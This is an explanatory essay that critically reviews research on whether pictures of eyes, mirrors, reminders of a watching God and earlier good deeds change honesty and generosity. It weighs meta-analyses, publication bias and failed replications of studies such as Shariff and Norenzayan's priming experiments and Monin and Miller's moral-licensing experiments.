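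In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that the risk of antisocial behaviour was 35% lower when pictures of eyes were displayed. If 20% of people litter without the pictures, for example, 13% would litter with them. Dear and colleagues compared this with a 16% fall in crime from security cameras and concluded that the evidence justified using eye posters, which cost very little. But a percentage fall in crime across a whole car park is hard to compare with a percentage fall in, say, littering near a poster.

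Both sets of results could be right. Littering breaks a rule, while keeping the money in a dictator game does not, and a watcher who objects to litter may not care how somebody divides £5. Dear and colleagues had predicted that pictures of eyes would reduce bad behaviour more consistently than they increase generosity, because people are especially sensitive to threats.

However, the 35% estimate may well be too high. The experiments averaged about 136 participants, or 68 in each of two groups. A study needs about 440 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 35% fall in littering, from 20% to 13%. With only 68, a fall from 20% is statistically significant only if the rate under the eyes is about 8% or lower. Publication bias towards significant results could therefore have inflated the estimate.

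A 2023 meta-analysis of 216 effects from 91 articles covered both good and bad behaviour. On average, pictures of eyes had a small but statistically significant effect. The effect on how much people did something was *g* = 0.12. Eyes also changed the odds of people doing it at all by a factor of about 1.26, which would reduce a littering rate of 20% to about 17%.

The same analysis found no significant difference between types of behaviour, although we would expect one if eyes prevented misconduct but did not increase generosity. Neither the type of experiment nor how long people saw the eyes made a significant difference. Such comparisons can miss real differences, but these results do not support the most popular explanations for the mixed findings. Published and unpublished studies did not differ significantly, which is weak evidence against publication bias, since a meta-analysis can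 include only the unpublished studies that researchers find. Pictures of eyes probably have a small effect on average, and little or none on how much money people give away in a laboratory.

### Quiet places and real coffee

In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle responds to two books that said the coffee-room experiment had failed to replicate. As far as Nettle knew, nobody had tried to repeat it. Nettle accepts that the laboratory results have not replicated reliably, but argues that pictures of eyes can improve behaviour when people are going about their ordinary business, do not know they are in an experiment, have few real people around them and would mostly not do the right thing otherwise. The coffee room met all four conditions. In a typical dictator game, people know they are in an experiment and many are generous anyway. Northover's analysis deliberately excluded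 field experiments like the coffee-room one.

Nettle is right that laboratory games cannot refute the coffee-room result, but ten weeks in one room is not strong evidence, even without a failed replication. Nettle also cites successful experiments in similar conditions, including one on charitable donations in a Japanese tavern and a campaign by the charity Keep Britain Tidy against dog fouling. However, Koornneef and colleagues reported in 2018 that surveillance cues did not increase altruism among anonymous strangers in the field. Nettle argues in part that a picture can add little in a laboratory because people there already feel watched. If so, we might expect real observers to add less there too, but Bradley and colleagues found that they had larger effects in the laboratory than in the field.

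Oda (2019), in *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?*, argues that the most important source of bias is the number of people nearby when participants decide whether to give. The best-known evidence comes from supermarket charity boxes, where, according to Van Lange and Manesi, pictures of eyes increased donations by about 60% in quiet weeks and about 30% in busy ones. In a crowd, real faces may draw attention away from the pictures, or people may feel too anonymous to worry about their reputation.

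Oda's explanation is plausible, and Northover's meta-analyses did not test it. But the evidence is mixed. In a 2013 littering experiment, Bateson, Nettle and others found that eyes worked better when more people were around. Quiet and busy weeks also differ in more than the number of faces, such as who comes in and how hurried they are. A better test would state the prediction in advance and randomly alternate eyes and flowers within both quiet and busy hours.

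If Nettle and Oda are right, eyes work best where there is no real watcher, which is also where they would be most useful. Van Lange and Manesi add that the good deed should require little sacrifice and that people should see the eyes only briefly. The coffee-room pictures stayed up for a week at a time, although each trip to make a drink was short. Van Lange and Manesi also recommend pairing the eyes with an explicit warning, and cite a university campus campaign that used both and reduced bicycle thefts by 62%. But a warning can make thieves think they are more likely to get caught, so we can't tell from this result what the eyes would have done alone.

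### A mirror behind the sweets

The field experiment closest to the apples-and-cookies joke used a mirror. In an earlier Halloween study, from 1976, anonymity clearly increased rule-breaking only among children in groups. The difference was not statistically significant among children who came alone, but Diener and colleagues had only 82 of them.

Identifying one child may have been enough to restrain a group. At some houses, the woman told the children that she would hold the smallest of them responsible for any missing sweets. 80% of the children broke the rule when the whole group was anonymous, but only 27% did when she had asked for the smallest child's name and address, perhaps because the others did not want to get a friend or younger sibling into trouble.

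Names make it easier to trace a theft, so these results fit Becker's rule at least as well as any theory about conscience. In 1979, Beaman, Diener and two colleagues published an experiment that tried to test self-awareness more directly. Trick-or-treaters were again told they could take one sweet, and the adult again left the room, but some houses had a large mirror behind the bowl. *Situational changes in self-awareness influence 3- and 4-year-olds’ self-regulation* (Ross, Anderson and Campbell, 2010) reports that 9% of children broke the rule with the mirror, compared with 38% without it. The 9% figure is for children who had also given their names and addresses (as the blog Everyday Psych explains), and the mirror reduced stealing only among those children.

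Nobody else can learn what a child did from a mirror, so a child who understands mirrors has no more reason to expect punishment when one is present. In 1972, Duval and Wicklund proposed that seeing themselves from the outside leads people to compare their behaviour with their standards. Those who fall short would then either behave better or get away from whatever is making them self-conscious. On this theory, the mirror acts on the self-image motive, whereas pictures of eyes act on the reputation motive.

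The two motives are hard to separate. Duval and Wicklund thought that audiences and cameras also make people self-aware, so a real watcher might affect behaviour partly in the same way as a mirror. It is also unclear why the mirror worked only when children had given their names. A child in a mask may see only a costume in the mirror until somebody asks their name. Alternatively, children who had just given their addresses had more reason to fear getting caught, and the mirror might have reminded them how recognisable they were.

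Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a mirror on 30 nursery children aged three and four. An experimenter hid a toy animal in a box, told the child not to look and left for 90 seconds. Every child did this three times, a week apart. In front of the mirror, 16 children peeked. With the mirror turned around, 20 did. When the mirror was turned around and the child also wore a costume and was called "zookeeper", 23 peeked. Only the difference between the mirror and costume conditions was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the mirror made the children more obedient, the costume made them less so, or both.

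## Whether the thought of a watching God changes behaviour

Many believers think that God sees a child take an extra sweet, disapproves of the theft and may punish it, whereas a mirror or a photograph of eyes cannot report it. According to the supernatural monitoring hypothesis, such beliefs make people behave better, even when no human being could find out what they did. In Becker's terms, an all-seeing God makes the probability of detection 1 everywhere, without police or auditors.

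### Gods and large societies

Gossip and the threat of revenge can keep most people honest in a small group, but strangers in a city have less to fear from each other. In the 2013 book *Big Gods*, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that belief in watchful, punishing gods helped solve this problem because people could trust strangers who feared the same god, and that groups with such gods therefore grew larger and spread their religion. Dominic Johnson, who studies evolution and politics, has emphasised the benefit to individuals more. Johnson and the psychologist Jesse Bering argued that gossip made selfishness dangerous, so people who acted less selfishly for fear of spirits also avoided punishment from their neighbours. One objection to their account is that the gods of most small societies neither know everything nor care much about morality.

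Scholars disagree about the historical evidence. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large, which would be too late to explain their growth. Critics showed that this result depended on treating missing records as evidence that a society had no such god. The team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis that reached a similar conclusion. In a 2015 study of Austronesian cultures, Joseph Watts and colleagues found that belief in supernatural punishment, including by ancestors and local spirits, tended to come before political complexity, but that belief in a moralising high god did not. Experiments cannot settle what happened thousands of years ago, but they can test whether thinking about a god changes behaviour now, as Norenzayan's argument requires.

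### Princess Alice

In 2011, Jared Piazza, Bering and Gordon Ingram published an experiment in which children played a throwing game whose rules made it very hard to win honestly. The experimenter left the room, and a hidden camera recorded whether the children cheated. Some children were alone, and some had an adult watching them. The experimenter had told the rest that an invisible person called Princess Alice was sitting in an empty chair.

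Children who said they believed in Princess Alice cheated about as rarely as children with a real adult in the room. Some of the sceptics cheated, but only after checking the chair.

The experimenters randomly chose which children heard about Princess Alice, but not which of them believed the story. Children who believe an unlikely story from an adult may also be more likely to obey adults. Piazza and colleagues adjusted for temperament, which only partly solves this problem. A child might also have taken the story as a hint that the experimenter was worried about cheating and would somehow find out about it.

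Adults may respond to similar stories. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Shariff and Norenzayan describe an earlier experiment in which some students heard in passing that someone had seen a dead student's ghost in the testing room. These students were less willing to cheat on a computer test than students who had heard nothing about a ghost.

### Hidden words and ten coins

A ghost story is memorable, so people may guess why they are hearing it. Shariff and Norenzayan tried to bring God to mind without anyone noticing, a technique psychologists call priming. They gave 25 students ten jumbled lists of five words and asked them to make a sentence from four of the words in each. For example, "felt she eradicate spirit the" becomes "she felt the spirit". Five of the lists contained a religious word: *spirit*, *divine*, *God*, *sacred* or *prophet*. Another 25 students did no word task.

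Each student then played an anonymous dictator game with ten $1 coins. Those who had unscrambled the religious words left an average of $4.22 for the other player, compared with $1.84 among the rest (*d* = 1.07). In the religious-words group, 52% left exactly half the money, compared with 12% of the other students.

In a second experiment, 75 adults from Vancouver unscrambled sentences. Those whose sentences contained religious words left $4.56 on average, compared with $2.56 for those given neutral words (*d* = 0.71). A third group, whose sentences contained *civic*, *jury*, *court*, *police* and *contract*, left $4.44.

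The third group makes the experiment harder to interpret. Police and courts catch wrongdoers, so words about them might have suggested a human watcher instead of a divine one. But perhaps any words connected with morality make people more generous, in which case the effect doesn't depend on the thought of a watching God. Shariff and Norenzayan discussed both possibilities and left the question to later research.

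The results for non-believers are also puzzling. In the first experiment, religious words raised giving by $2.95 among atheists and by $1.88 among theists, though a reminder that God is watching should not have much effect on people who think there is no God. In the second experiment, which used a stricter definition of atheism, the words had no detectable effect on atheists.

In both experiments, belief in God was a poor predictor of giving among people who had seen no religious or legal words (correlations of 0.23 and −0.12, neither statistically significant). These small groups provided no clear evidence that belief in God makes people more generous to strangers without a recent reminder of God.

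### Attempts to repeat the result

With 25 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured *d* is about 0.57 or more. If the true effect were 0.24, the experiment would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference.

FORRT's atlas entry for *God Is Watching You* lists two failed attempts to repeat the study. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough ran a larger, preregistered version in 2015 and found no significant effect of religious words. In 2017, Miyatake and Higuchi found none among Japanese students.

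Shariff and Norenzayan replied to Gomes and McCullough by asking whether the effect was unreliable or occurred only under certain conditions. One possible limit is that religious words affect only people who are already religious. A 2016 meta-analysis led by Shariff supported this. Across 93 published and unpublished studies with many kinds of outcome, religious reminders had a fairly consistent effect on religious people but no reliable effect on others. Miyatake and Higuchi proposed a different limit, that words drawn from Western Christianity might mean little to Japanese students.

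The hidden words still had no clear effect in experiments that addressed these two limits. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) reported two more experiments, in which Bayesian analyses favoured no effect of hidden words on giving, even among religious people. As for foreign vocabulary, *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* (Nichols, Lang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Mark Aveyard in which participants in the Middle East unscrambled Arabic sentences with religious themes. They then marked their own maths tests and could earn more by exaggerating their scores. The religious sentences did not make them more honest.

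Meta-analyses have not settled the matter, partly because the answer depends on how researchers correct for publication bias. Another team used two methods to reanalyse the studies that Shariff and colleagues had collected. The first checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones and estimates what a study of unlimited size would find. Its results suggested that publication bias could explain the whole effect. The second, a Bayesian correction, suggested that a real effect remained. Nichols and colleagues point out that the first method can be unreliable when true effects are small or vary a lot between studies. The reanalysis team concluded that only a large preregistered replication could resolve the disagreement.

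The most recent estimate for the dictator game comes from Ruberto's *Divine Prosociality* (2024). Across 19 experiments, religious reminders raised giving by an average of *g* = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.41). The results varied widely. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread Ruberto estimated, 95% of them lie between about −0.4 and 0.9. The standard test found no sign of publication bias, but it can easily miss bias with so few studies and so much variation. Billingsley and colleagues pooled only the dictator games with hidden reminders and found a small average effect that was not significantly different from zero. Hidden religious words probably have little or no effect on how much money people give away.

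### Asking people to think about God

Explicit reminders of religion have worked better than subtle ones. In Billingsley and colleagues' two experiments, they led to slightly larger gifts, though only among religious people. That pattern is expected from the boundary-conditions reply, but these reminders were hard for participants to miss.

In 2023, Michael Pasek, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues reported a similar effect in much larger field and online experiments, with more than 4,700 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the Middle East, Fiji and the United States. Participants played dictator games with anonymous strangers. Asking them to think about God first increased giving by about 11%, or roughly 4% of the total stake, and the increase was as large for strangers from other religions as for those from the participant's own.

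*In Their God We Trust* (Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues, 2025) used a two-player game to study trust. Player A starts with some money and can send any part of it to player B. The researchers triple whatever A sends, and B decides how much to return. Sending money therefore requires trust, and returning it shows that the trust was deserved. Each of the 1,784 participants played both roles, first without any mention of God and then in a version where B was told to think about God and how God would want them to behave. A knew about this instruction before deciding how much to send.

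| Participants | Share B returned without the reminder | Increase with it | Share A sent without the reminder | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 646 Christians and Muslims in the US | 47.2% | 13.0 points | 59.3% | 6.6 points |
| 599 Jews and Muslims in Israel | 40.6% | 5.6 points | 50.4% | 6.5 points |
| 539 Christians and Hindus in Fiji | 45.2% | 4.1 points | 49.9% | 2.7 points |

In the American study, A began with $5 and B could receive up to $15, so an extra 13 percentage points of that $15 is about $1.95. A was not the one who had to think about God, so the increases in what A sent suggest that people expect others to behave better when those others have God in mind, even if they worship a different god.

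The design makes it hard to know how much of the change came from the thought of God. Everyone played without the reminder first, so practice or second thoughts could account for some of it. People could also have guessed what the researchers expected, because they made the same decision twice and were asked to consider God's wishes only the second time. A comparison group asked to consider a respected friend's wishes would have helped.

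Pasek and colleagues acknowledge that feeling watched is only one possible reason for the change, and their Israeli results suggest that it is not the only one. Thinking about God led Jewish participants to return 8.8 points more to other Jews but made no significant difference to what they returned to Muslims. Muslim participants returned about 7.4 points more, with a similar increase for both groups of partners. A God who sees everything would see how Jewish participants treated both groups, so the difference is easier to explain if thinking about God made people consider what they owed to whom. The researchers ran this study soon after the violence between Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel in May 2021, which may have affected the results.

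Explicit reminders do not always work. Asking people to recall the Ten Commandments did not reduce cheating in the 25-laboratory replication. That task involved recalling a list, though, while Pasek and colleagues asked their participants what God would want them to do with the money in front of them.

### Games in eight societies, then fifteen

Norenzayan's theory is about what people believe all the time, so researchers have also compared believers in different kinds of gods. In 2016, Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues reported on 591 people in eight communities, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, herders in Siberia and villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu. They used a game in which players can cheat without being caught. Each player has 30 coins and two cups. In one version, one cup is for the player and the other is for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, the player mentally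 picks a cup, then rolls a die with two colours. The colour rolled determines whether the coin goes in the chosen cup or the other one.

Only the player knows which cup they had in mind, so nobody can prove that a particular roll was dishonest. An honest player puts 15 coins in the stranger's cup on average, and about one honest player in 20 will put in ten or fewer by chance. Researchers can detect cheating only in the averages of many players.

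People who described their god as more knowledgeable and more punishing put more coins in the distant stranger's cup. In 2019, Martin Lang and colleagues extended the project to 2,228 people in 15 societies. People who believed in a watchful, punishing god tended to favour their own community less in the coin game and to give more to distant people of the same religion in dictator games. Results for people of other religions differed between societies.

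These studies support the hypothesis better than the word puzzles do. They cover many religions, and the game gives people no reason to fear being caught by another person. But researchers can't randomly assign people's beliefs about God. Fair-minded people may be more likely to imagine that God is strict about fairness, and a community that teaches children to fear God probably also teaches them to share. The project also reminded some players of religion, which researchers can randomise, but the reminders had inconsistent effects across the 15 societies.

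Another correlation suggests that expecting God to punish wrongdoing matters as much as believing that God sees it. In a 2011 study by Shariff and Norenzayan, believing and non-believing students cheated about equally on a maths test, but believers who saw God as punishing cheated less than those who saw God as loving and forgiving. This fits Becker's rule, since even certain detection deters nobody if there is no penalty.

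### How a believer can act like the child

The child in the joke believes that God is watching but still helps people to cookies. One explanation may be that the child expects forgiveness. Another is that punishment after death is far off, and people often give less weight to distant punishment than to a cookie they can eat now.

A third is that people do not always use the idea of God they say they hold. Students in Barrett and Keil's memory experiment recalled stories as if God could do only one thing at a time. Barrett later called the idea people profess "theological correctness". They can state it when they have time to think, but while following a story or reaching for food, they may fall back on what they know about people and picture a God who, like Princess Alice, is in one place and has to look at something to see it. The experiment did not measure behaviour, so it cannot show that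 people cheat more when they picture God as busy elsewhere.

People may also assume that God pays more attention to some things than to others. In 2012, Purzycki and colleagues asked people quick questions about what God knows. Participants answered faster when asked about someone's misdeeds than about morally trivial facts, although an all-knowing God knows both equally well. Someone who thinks of God mainly as a judge of wrongdoing has little reason to think about God while taking cookies, since there is no rule about taking them.

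Finally, a believer may not think of God at the right moment. Suppose both trays have a limit of one, and a child is always tempted to take more and holds back only when God comes to mind. If the note brings God to mind on 60% of visits to the apples, but God comes to mind on only 10% of visits to the cookies, the child will break the rule on 40% of apple visits and 90% of cookie visits. This could happen even if the child always believes that God sees both trays perfectly, which makes Becker's *p* 1 at each. The difference comes entirely from how often the child thinks of God.

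### Sundays and the call to prayer

If the effect of belief depends on what comes to mind, believers should behave better at times and places that remind them of their religion. Several field studies have found this pattern.

In a study published in 2015, Erik Duhaime let 69 shopkeepers in Marrakesh choose between taking some money for themselves, having a larger sum go to charity, and splitting the money between the two. Every shopkeeper who decided while the Muslim call to prayer was audible gave the full amount to charity, compared with about 60% of those who decided at other times. The study was small, and the effect may have come from concern for reputation. Everyone in the street hears the call, so shopkeepers may have cared more at that moment about looking devout to neighbours or to the researcher.

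Aveyard's second experiment tested the call to prayer away from the street. Participants who listened to it reported their maths test scores more honestly than those who did not. Hidden religious words had made no difference in the first experiment, and Aveyard suggested that a religious cue affects behaviour only if people already connect it deeply with their faith.

Religious music has given weaker results. Nichols and colleagues tested 408 people at universities in the Czech Republic, Japan and the United States. Participants judged 200 times which half of a screen contained more dots, and earned more whenever they chose the right-hand side, whether or not it was correct. During the task, some heard religious instrumental music from their own culture, and others heard secular music, white noise or nothing. The type of sound made no overall difference to cheating. Nichols and colleagues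 also could not replicate an earlier finding by Lang and colleagues that religious music made more religious people more honest. They did find less cheating during religious music among people who belonged to the religion it came from and took part in its rituals. This result would make sense if people learn in worship what the music means, but it needs to be tested in a new study because it came from supplementary analyses done after the main prediction had failed.

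In a study published in 2010, Deepak Malhotra examined whether the day of worship affected bidding in online charity auctions. Bidders who had been outbid received a message encouraging them to bid again. When the message appealed to them to help the charity, religious people were more likely than others to respond on the day they usually went to worship, which was Sunday for the Christians in the study. On other days, the two groups responded at similar rates. The Sunday difference also disappeared when the message appealed to bidders' competitive spirit instead.

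Malhotra found that good behaviour rose on one day, while Benjamin Edelman's result resembles the two trays. In 2009, Edelman examined subscriptions to a large US seller of online pornography. Areas where more people regularly attended religious services bought about as many subscriptions as other areas, but made a smaller proportion of their purchases on Sundays. Edelman therefore suggested that churchgoers were moving their purchases to other days.

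Edelman's data cannot establish that churchgoers moved their purchases from Sunday to other days. Edelman compared areas, not people, so the buyers may not have been the churchgoers. Any churchgoers who did buy subscriptions may have spent Sunday at church and with family, with less opportunity to buy in private. We also do not know how many subscriptions these areas would have bought if Sunday were like any other day.

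### Watching or salience

A God who sees everything would see what people buy on any day of the week, so the Sunday results suggest that salience, meaning how readily something comes to mind, matters more than the belief itself. But the results don't show what becomes salient. Church bells might remind people that God is watching, or that giving to charity is good.

"Like a Camera in the Sky", a 2012 paper by Will Gervais and Norenzayan, provides the best experimental evidence for the watching explanation. They found that thinking about God made believers more aware of how others might see them and led them to describe themselves in more flattering terms, as people often do in front of an audience. These were answers to questionnaires, though, and someone who wants to look good may not behave any better. The link between punishing gods and fairness in the coin game also favours the watching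 explanation, because a reminder of what is right should work whether or not anyone will enforce it.

Other results favour a simpler explanation, that religious words remind people of moral standards. In Shariff and Norenzayan's small second experiment, words about courts and contracts had nearly the same effect as words about God. Billingsley and colleagues found no support for the idea that reminders work better on people who see God as punishing. Reminders can also influence behaviour when they have nothing to do with being watched. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) pooled 351 studies in which people came across words or other cues in passing, such as the word "go" to suggest action, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.37. If that average is right, a religious word could make people kinder for the same reason that "go" makes them more active.

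Varying the note at the school lunch could separate the two explanations. At some lunches, the note on the apples would read "Take only one. God is watching", and at others, "Take only one. God is generous". Both notes state the rule and bring God to mind, but only the first mentions watching. If believing children take equally few apples with either note, mentioning that God is watching has no additional effect. The cookies would provide a second test, because a child who reads that God is generous has no reason to conclude that God is looking at the apples rather than the cookies.

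## Moral licensing: whether good behaviour excuses later bad behaviour

Research on moral licensing suggests that behaving well can make people more likely to behave badly afterwards. For example, a child who takes only one apple because of the nun's note has still done the right thing, and that could make the child greedier at the next tray. The idea became popular among psychologists in the 2000s, but most large experiments since 2014 have failed to find the effect. It may still occur when somebody is watching, although there is little evidence for that.

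In a typical licensing experiment, one group does, remembers or imagines something good, while a control group does something neutral. Everyone then gets the same chance to be selfish, dishonest or prejudiced. A positive effect size means the first group behaved worse than the control group (licensing), and a negative one means it behaved better (consistency).

### Credits and credentials

*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) distinguishes two ways in which a good act might excuse a bad one. On the credits account, a good act is like a deposit in a bank. People know that what they are about to do is wrong, but they feel that their earlier good act offsets it. On the credentials account, a good act changes how people interpret the next one. A manager who dismisses a Black employee for poor work might worry that the real reason was racism. A record of treating Black colleagues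 fairly makes the innocent explanation easier to believe.

A child using credits would think, "Four cookies is greedy, but I only took one apple." A child using credentials would think, "I left the apples for other people, so I can't be greedy. I must just be hungry."

| | Credits | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| How the person sees the second act | As bad as ever | As less bad, or not bad at all |
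| How they feel afterwards | Worse about themselves | No worse |
| How much they can excuse | Only as much as they have earned | Any number of acts, if each has an innocent explanation |
| Where a licence should work | Almost anywhere, unless the person would look like a hypocrite | On ambiguous acts in the same area of life as the good one |

Either process could work through the reputation motive or the self-image motive, because people can build up credit with others or with themselves. When Merritt and colleagues wrote their review, most published results fitted both accounts.

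### Hiring the best applicant

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the best-known licensing experiments. In the second of the three, 132 Princeton undergraduates made two hiring decisions.

The students first chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm. Each application included a photograph, name, college, major and grade average. The researchers made the fourth applicant the obvious choice, with an economics major from a prestigious college and the highest grades. In the control group, this applicant was a white man. For the other students, it was a Black man or a white woman with the same qualifications. The other four applicants were always white men. The photograph therefore determined whether a student who wanted the best candidate would hire a Black man, a white woman or a white man.

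After three filler questions, the students considered a second job. Half of them imagined being the police chief of a small, historically white town. Officers there told racist jokes, and a Black patrolman had quit within a year because of the hostility. The chief regretted this but did not want to cause unrest in an effective force. These students said whether an officer's job there was better suited to any one ethnicity. The other half said whether a man or a woman would be better at selling cement to building contractors. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference, and higher numbers meant a preference for a white person or a man.

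Students who had seen a Black or female star applicant averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 in the control group (a *d* of about 0.44). The effect was similar for race and gender. Leaving out the 22 students who had not chosen the star widened the gap to 4.9 against 4.3, but comparing all the students is safer, because dropping people for their choices can make the groups differ in other ways.

Choosing the best applicant required no virtue, since rejecting that person would have hurt the firm. Monin and Miller made this point themselves and compared the effect to tokenism, in which an organisation treats a few minority hires as proof of its fairness.

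It is less clear that the students then did anything bad. The police question included a practical reason to prefer a white recruit, and some students may have already believed that reason. Monin and Miller thought that credentials made people less afraid of looking prejudiced, without making them more prejudiced. Speaking more freely about a hypothetical job is also very different from stealing or cheating.

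In their first experiment, the good act was a different one, rejecting sexist statements. Some students judged whether statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong, while others judged milder versions with "some" in place of "most". Those who saw the harsher statements rejected more of them, an average of 4.15 out of five compared with 2.49. Men who had judged the harsher statements then favoured a man for the cement job more strongly than men who had judged the milder ones (5.1 against 4.4), but women did not show this effect. Some women said the statements had annoyed them, which may have put them on guard. Another 39 men rated only how ambiguous the statements were. Reading the harsher version did not make these men favour a man, so the effect seems to have depended on rejecting the statements.

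The third experiment tested whether credentials work by changing how others see a person or how people see themselves. It had only 30 students, in three groups. One group hired the Black star applicant and answered the police question for the same experimenter. In another group, a second experimenter came in after the hiring task and asked the students to answer the police question for a separate study. As far as the students could tell, this experimenter would never find out whom they had hired. The average answers to the police question were 4.9 with one experimenter, 4.8 with two and 4.2 in the control group.

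Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as impressing observers, because credentials that only impressed observers should have had no effect with an experimenter who did not know about them. But groups of about ten are too small to establish that the results of 4.9 and 4.8 are really the same. Somebody was also going to read the second answer in every group, so the experiment did not test what people do when nobody will know.

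### A licence for almost anything

Over the following decade, researchers reported moral licensing in many other settings. In experiments that Merritt and colleagues reviewed, people gave less to charity after writing about themselves with words such as "fair" and "kind". People who had shopped from a mostly "green" selection of products cheated more for money than people who had shopped from a conventional one. Just before the 2008 US election, Obama supporters who had a chance to endorse him were more likely to say that a police job suited a white person.

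Imagining a good deed seemed to have a licensing effect too. Khan and Dhar paid people $2 and asked some of them to imagine agreeing to help another student for a few hours. These people donated less of their payment than a control group did. In another of their studies, people were more likely to choose a chocolate-chip cookie over a low-fat yogurt if they expected to face the same choice a week later. Khan and Dhar argued that people excused the cookie by planning to have the yogurt next time.

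People may try to establish moral credentials before they do something questionable. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to show that they were sensitive to racism. This makes licensing hard to study outside experiments, because a good act that comes before a bad one may be preparation for it rather than its cause.

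Researchers can look for licensing after good deeds that are real, remembered, imagined or only planned, which gives them many chances to find an effect by luck. Some experiments also lacked a neutral control group. Conway and Peetz, for example, found that people who recalled a recent good deed gave less to charity than people who recalled a recent bad one. This could be because the good memory made the first group less generous or because guilt made the second group more generous. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) calls such studies "donut" designs because they lack a neutral condition in the middle.

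Guilt is a serious rival explanation to moral licensing. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 effects of doing, recalling or imagining something bad. People were more likely to do something good afterwards than control groups were (*g* = 0.27). When Rotella and Barclay repeated Conway and Peetz's experiment and added a neutral group, people who recalled a good deed gave more than both other groups.

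### The average effect

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 people. With about 40 in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured *d* is about 0.44 or more. A study would need about 165 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.31. Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, as we would expect from publication bias.

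Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the larger of two existing collections of licensing studies, using two corrections for publication bias. The average effect was −0.05 with a correction that compares small studies with large ones, and 0.18 with one that estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high, so the true effect could be small or zero.

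The older collections were also biased because they included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing. Statistical corrections for missing results do not address this bias. Ferguson and colleagues also included experiments that used much the same design to test for consistency. Many used the "foot in the door" technique, in which people agree to a small request and then receive a larger one. In a 1979 study, for example, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

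Across 217 effects and 31,242 people, the average effect was *g* = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. This average combined opposite results. When the second act was harmful, such as cheating or discriminating, the studies showed licensing on average (*g* = 0.25). When it was helpful, such as giving to charity, the foot-in-the-door studies showed a moderate consistency effect (*g* = −0.44), and the average in the other studies was 0.03.

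The same two corrections reduced the licensing effect for harmful acts to −0.04 and 0.004. The foot-in-the-door result was more robust. The first correction found no sign of bias in it, and the second put it at −0.47. But most foot-in-the-door studies were small, and Ferguson and colleagues had no unpublished ones to include. People who agree to two requests in a row may also do so as much because they find it awkward to refuse as for moral reasons.

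Ferguson and colleagues' results matched neither the credits nor the credentials account. Under the credits account, people should avoid plainly wrong acts in the same area as their earlier good one, because these look hypocritical, but studies of such acts showed an average licensing effect of 0.25. Under the credentials account, licensing should be strongest for ambiguous acts in the same area, but studies of those showed consistency instead (−0.16). These tests treated a failure to help as ambiguous and any harmful act as plainly wrong, so Monin and Miller's police question was classed as plainly wrong. When Ferguson and colleagues re-sorted the harmful acts by whether an innocent explanation was available, all the averages were close to zero.

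### Repeating the experiments

The most encouraging replication came from Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories run the same studies. In 2016 it repeated Monin and Miller's experiment on rejecting sexist statements with 3,286 people. The effect was statistically significant, but *d* was only 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Detecting an effect of 0.15 reliably takes about 700 people in each group, and hardly any licensing study has been that large.

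Other studies found no licensing effect. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) reported that writing about one's own good traits did not reduce giving or cooperation in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* reported a preregistered online experiment with 1,765 people, in which remembering past environmentally friendly behaviour did not reduce support for a green energy policy. The same researchers also failed to replicate the finding that buying green products leads to cheating.

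In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan but before any data were collected. For race, the effect was close to zero, with a *d* between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants they included. For gender, the effect was the opposite of licensing, with a *d* between −0.38 and −0.50. People who had seen a female star applicant were less inclined to say that the cement job suited a man.

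In the editor's summary of the reviews, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) called this a "resounding non-replication". That is fair for race, but the gender result looks like consistency, or perhaps like people noticing that the study was about sexism. One reviewer, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that the meaning of the first task might have changed. Students in 2001 may have felt that they were choosing a Black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, while people today may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it. Consistent with this suggestion, people in the new study were more likely to choose the star applicant when that applicant was Black or female than when he was a white man. However, neither study measured how moral the choice felt.

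*Moral Licensing*, a slide presentation from October 2024 by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes an audit of randomly chosen licensing experiments, which avoids the objection that the researchers picked unusually weak ones to repeat. The team started with 224 articles and found about 110 experiments that they could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one, with a preregistered plan and two and a half times as many participants as the original. The audit covered 25 findings, because some experiments tested two.

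| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of them only marginally significant. The replications went in the same direction as the originals 64% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. If the replications measured the true effects, the median original study had about an 11% chance of detecting its effect. At that rate, it is unlikely that 73% of the originals would have found licensing unless researchers or journals were selecting results.

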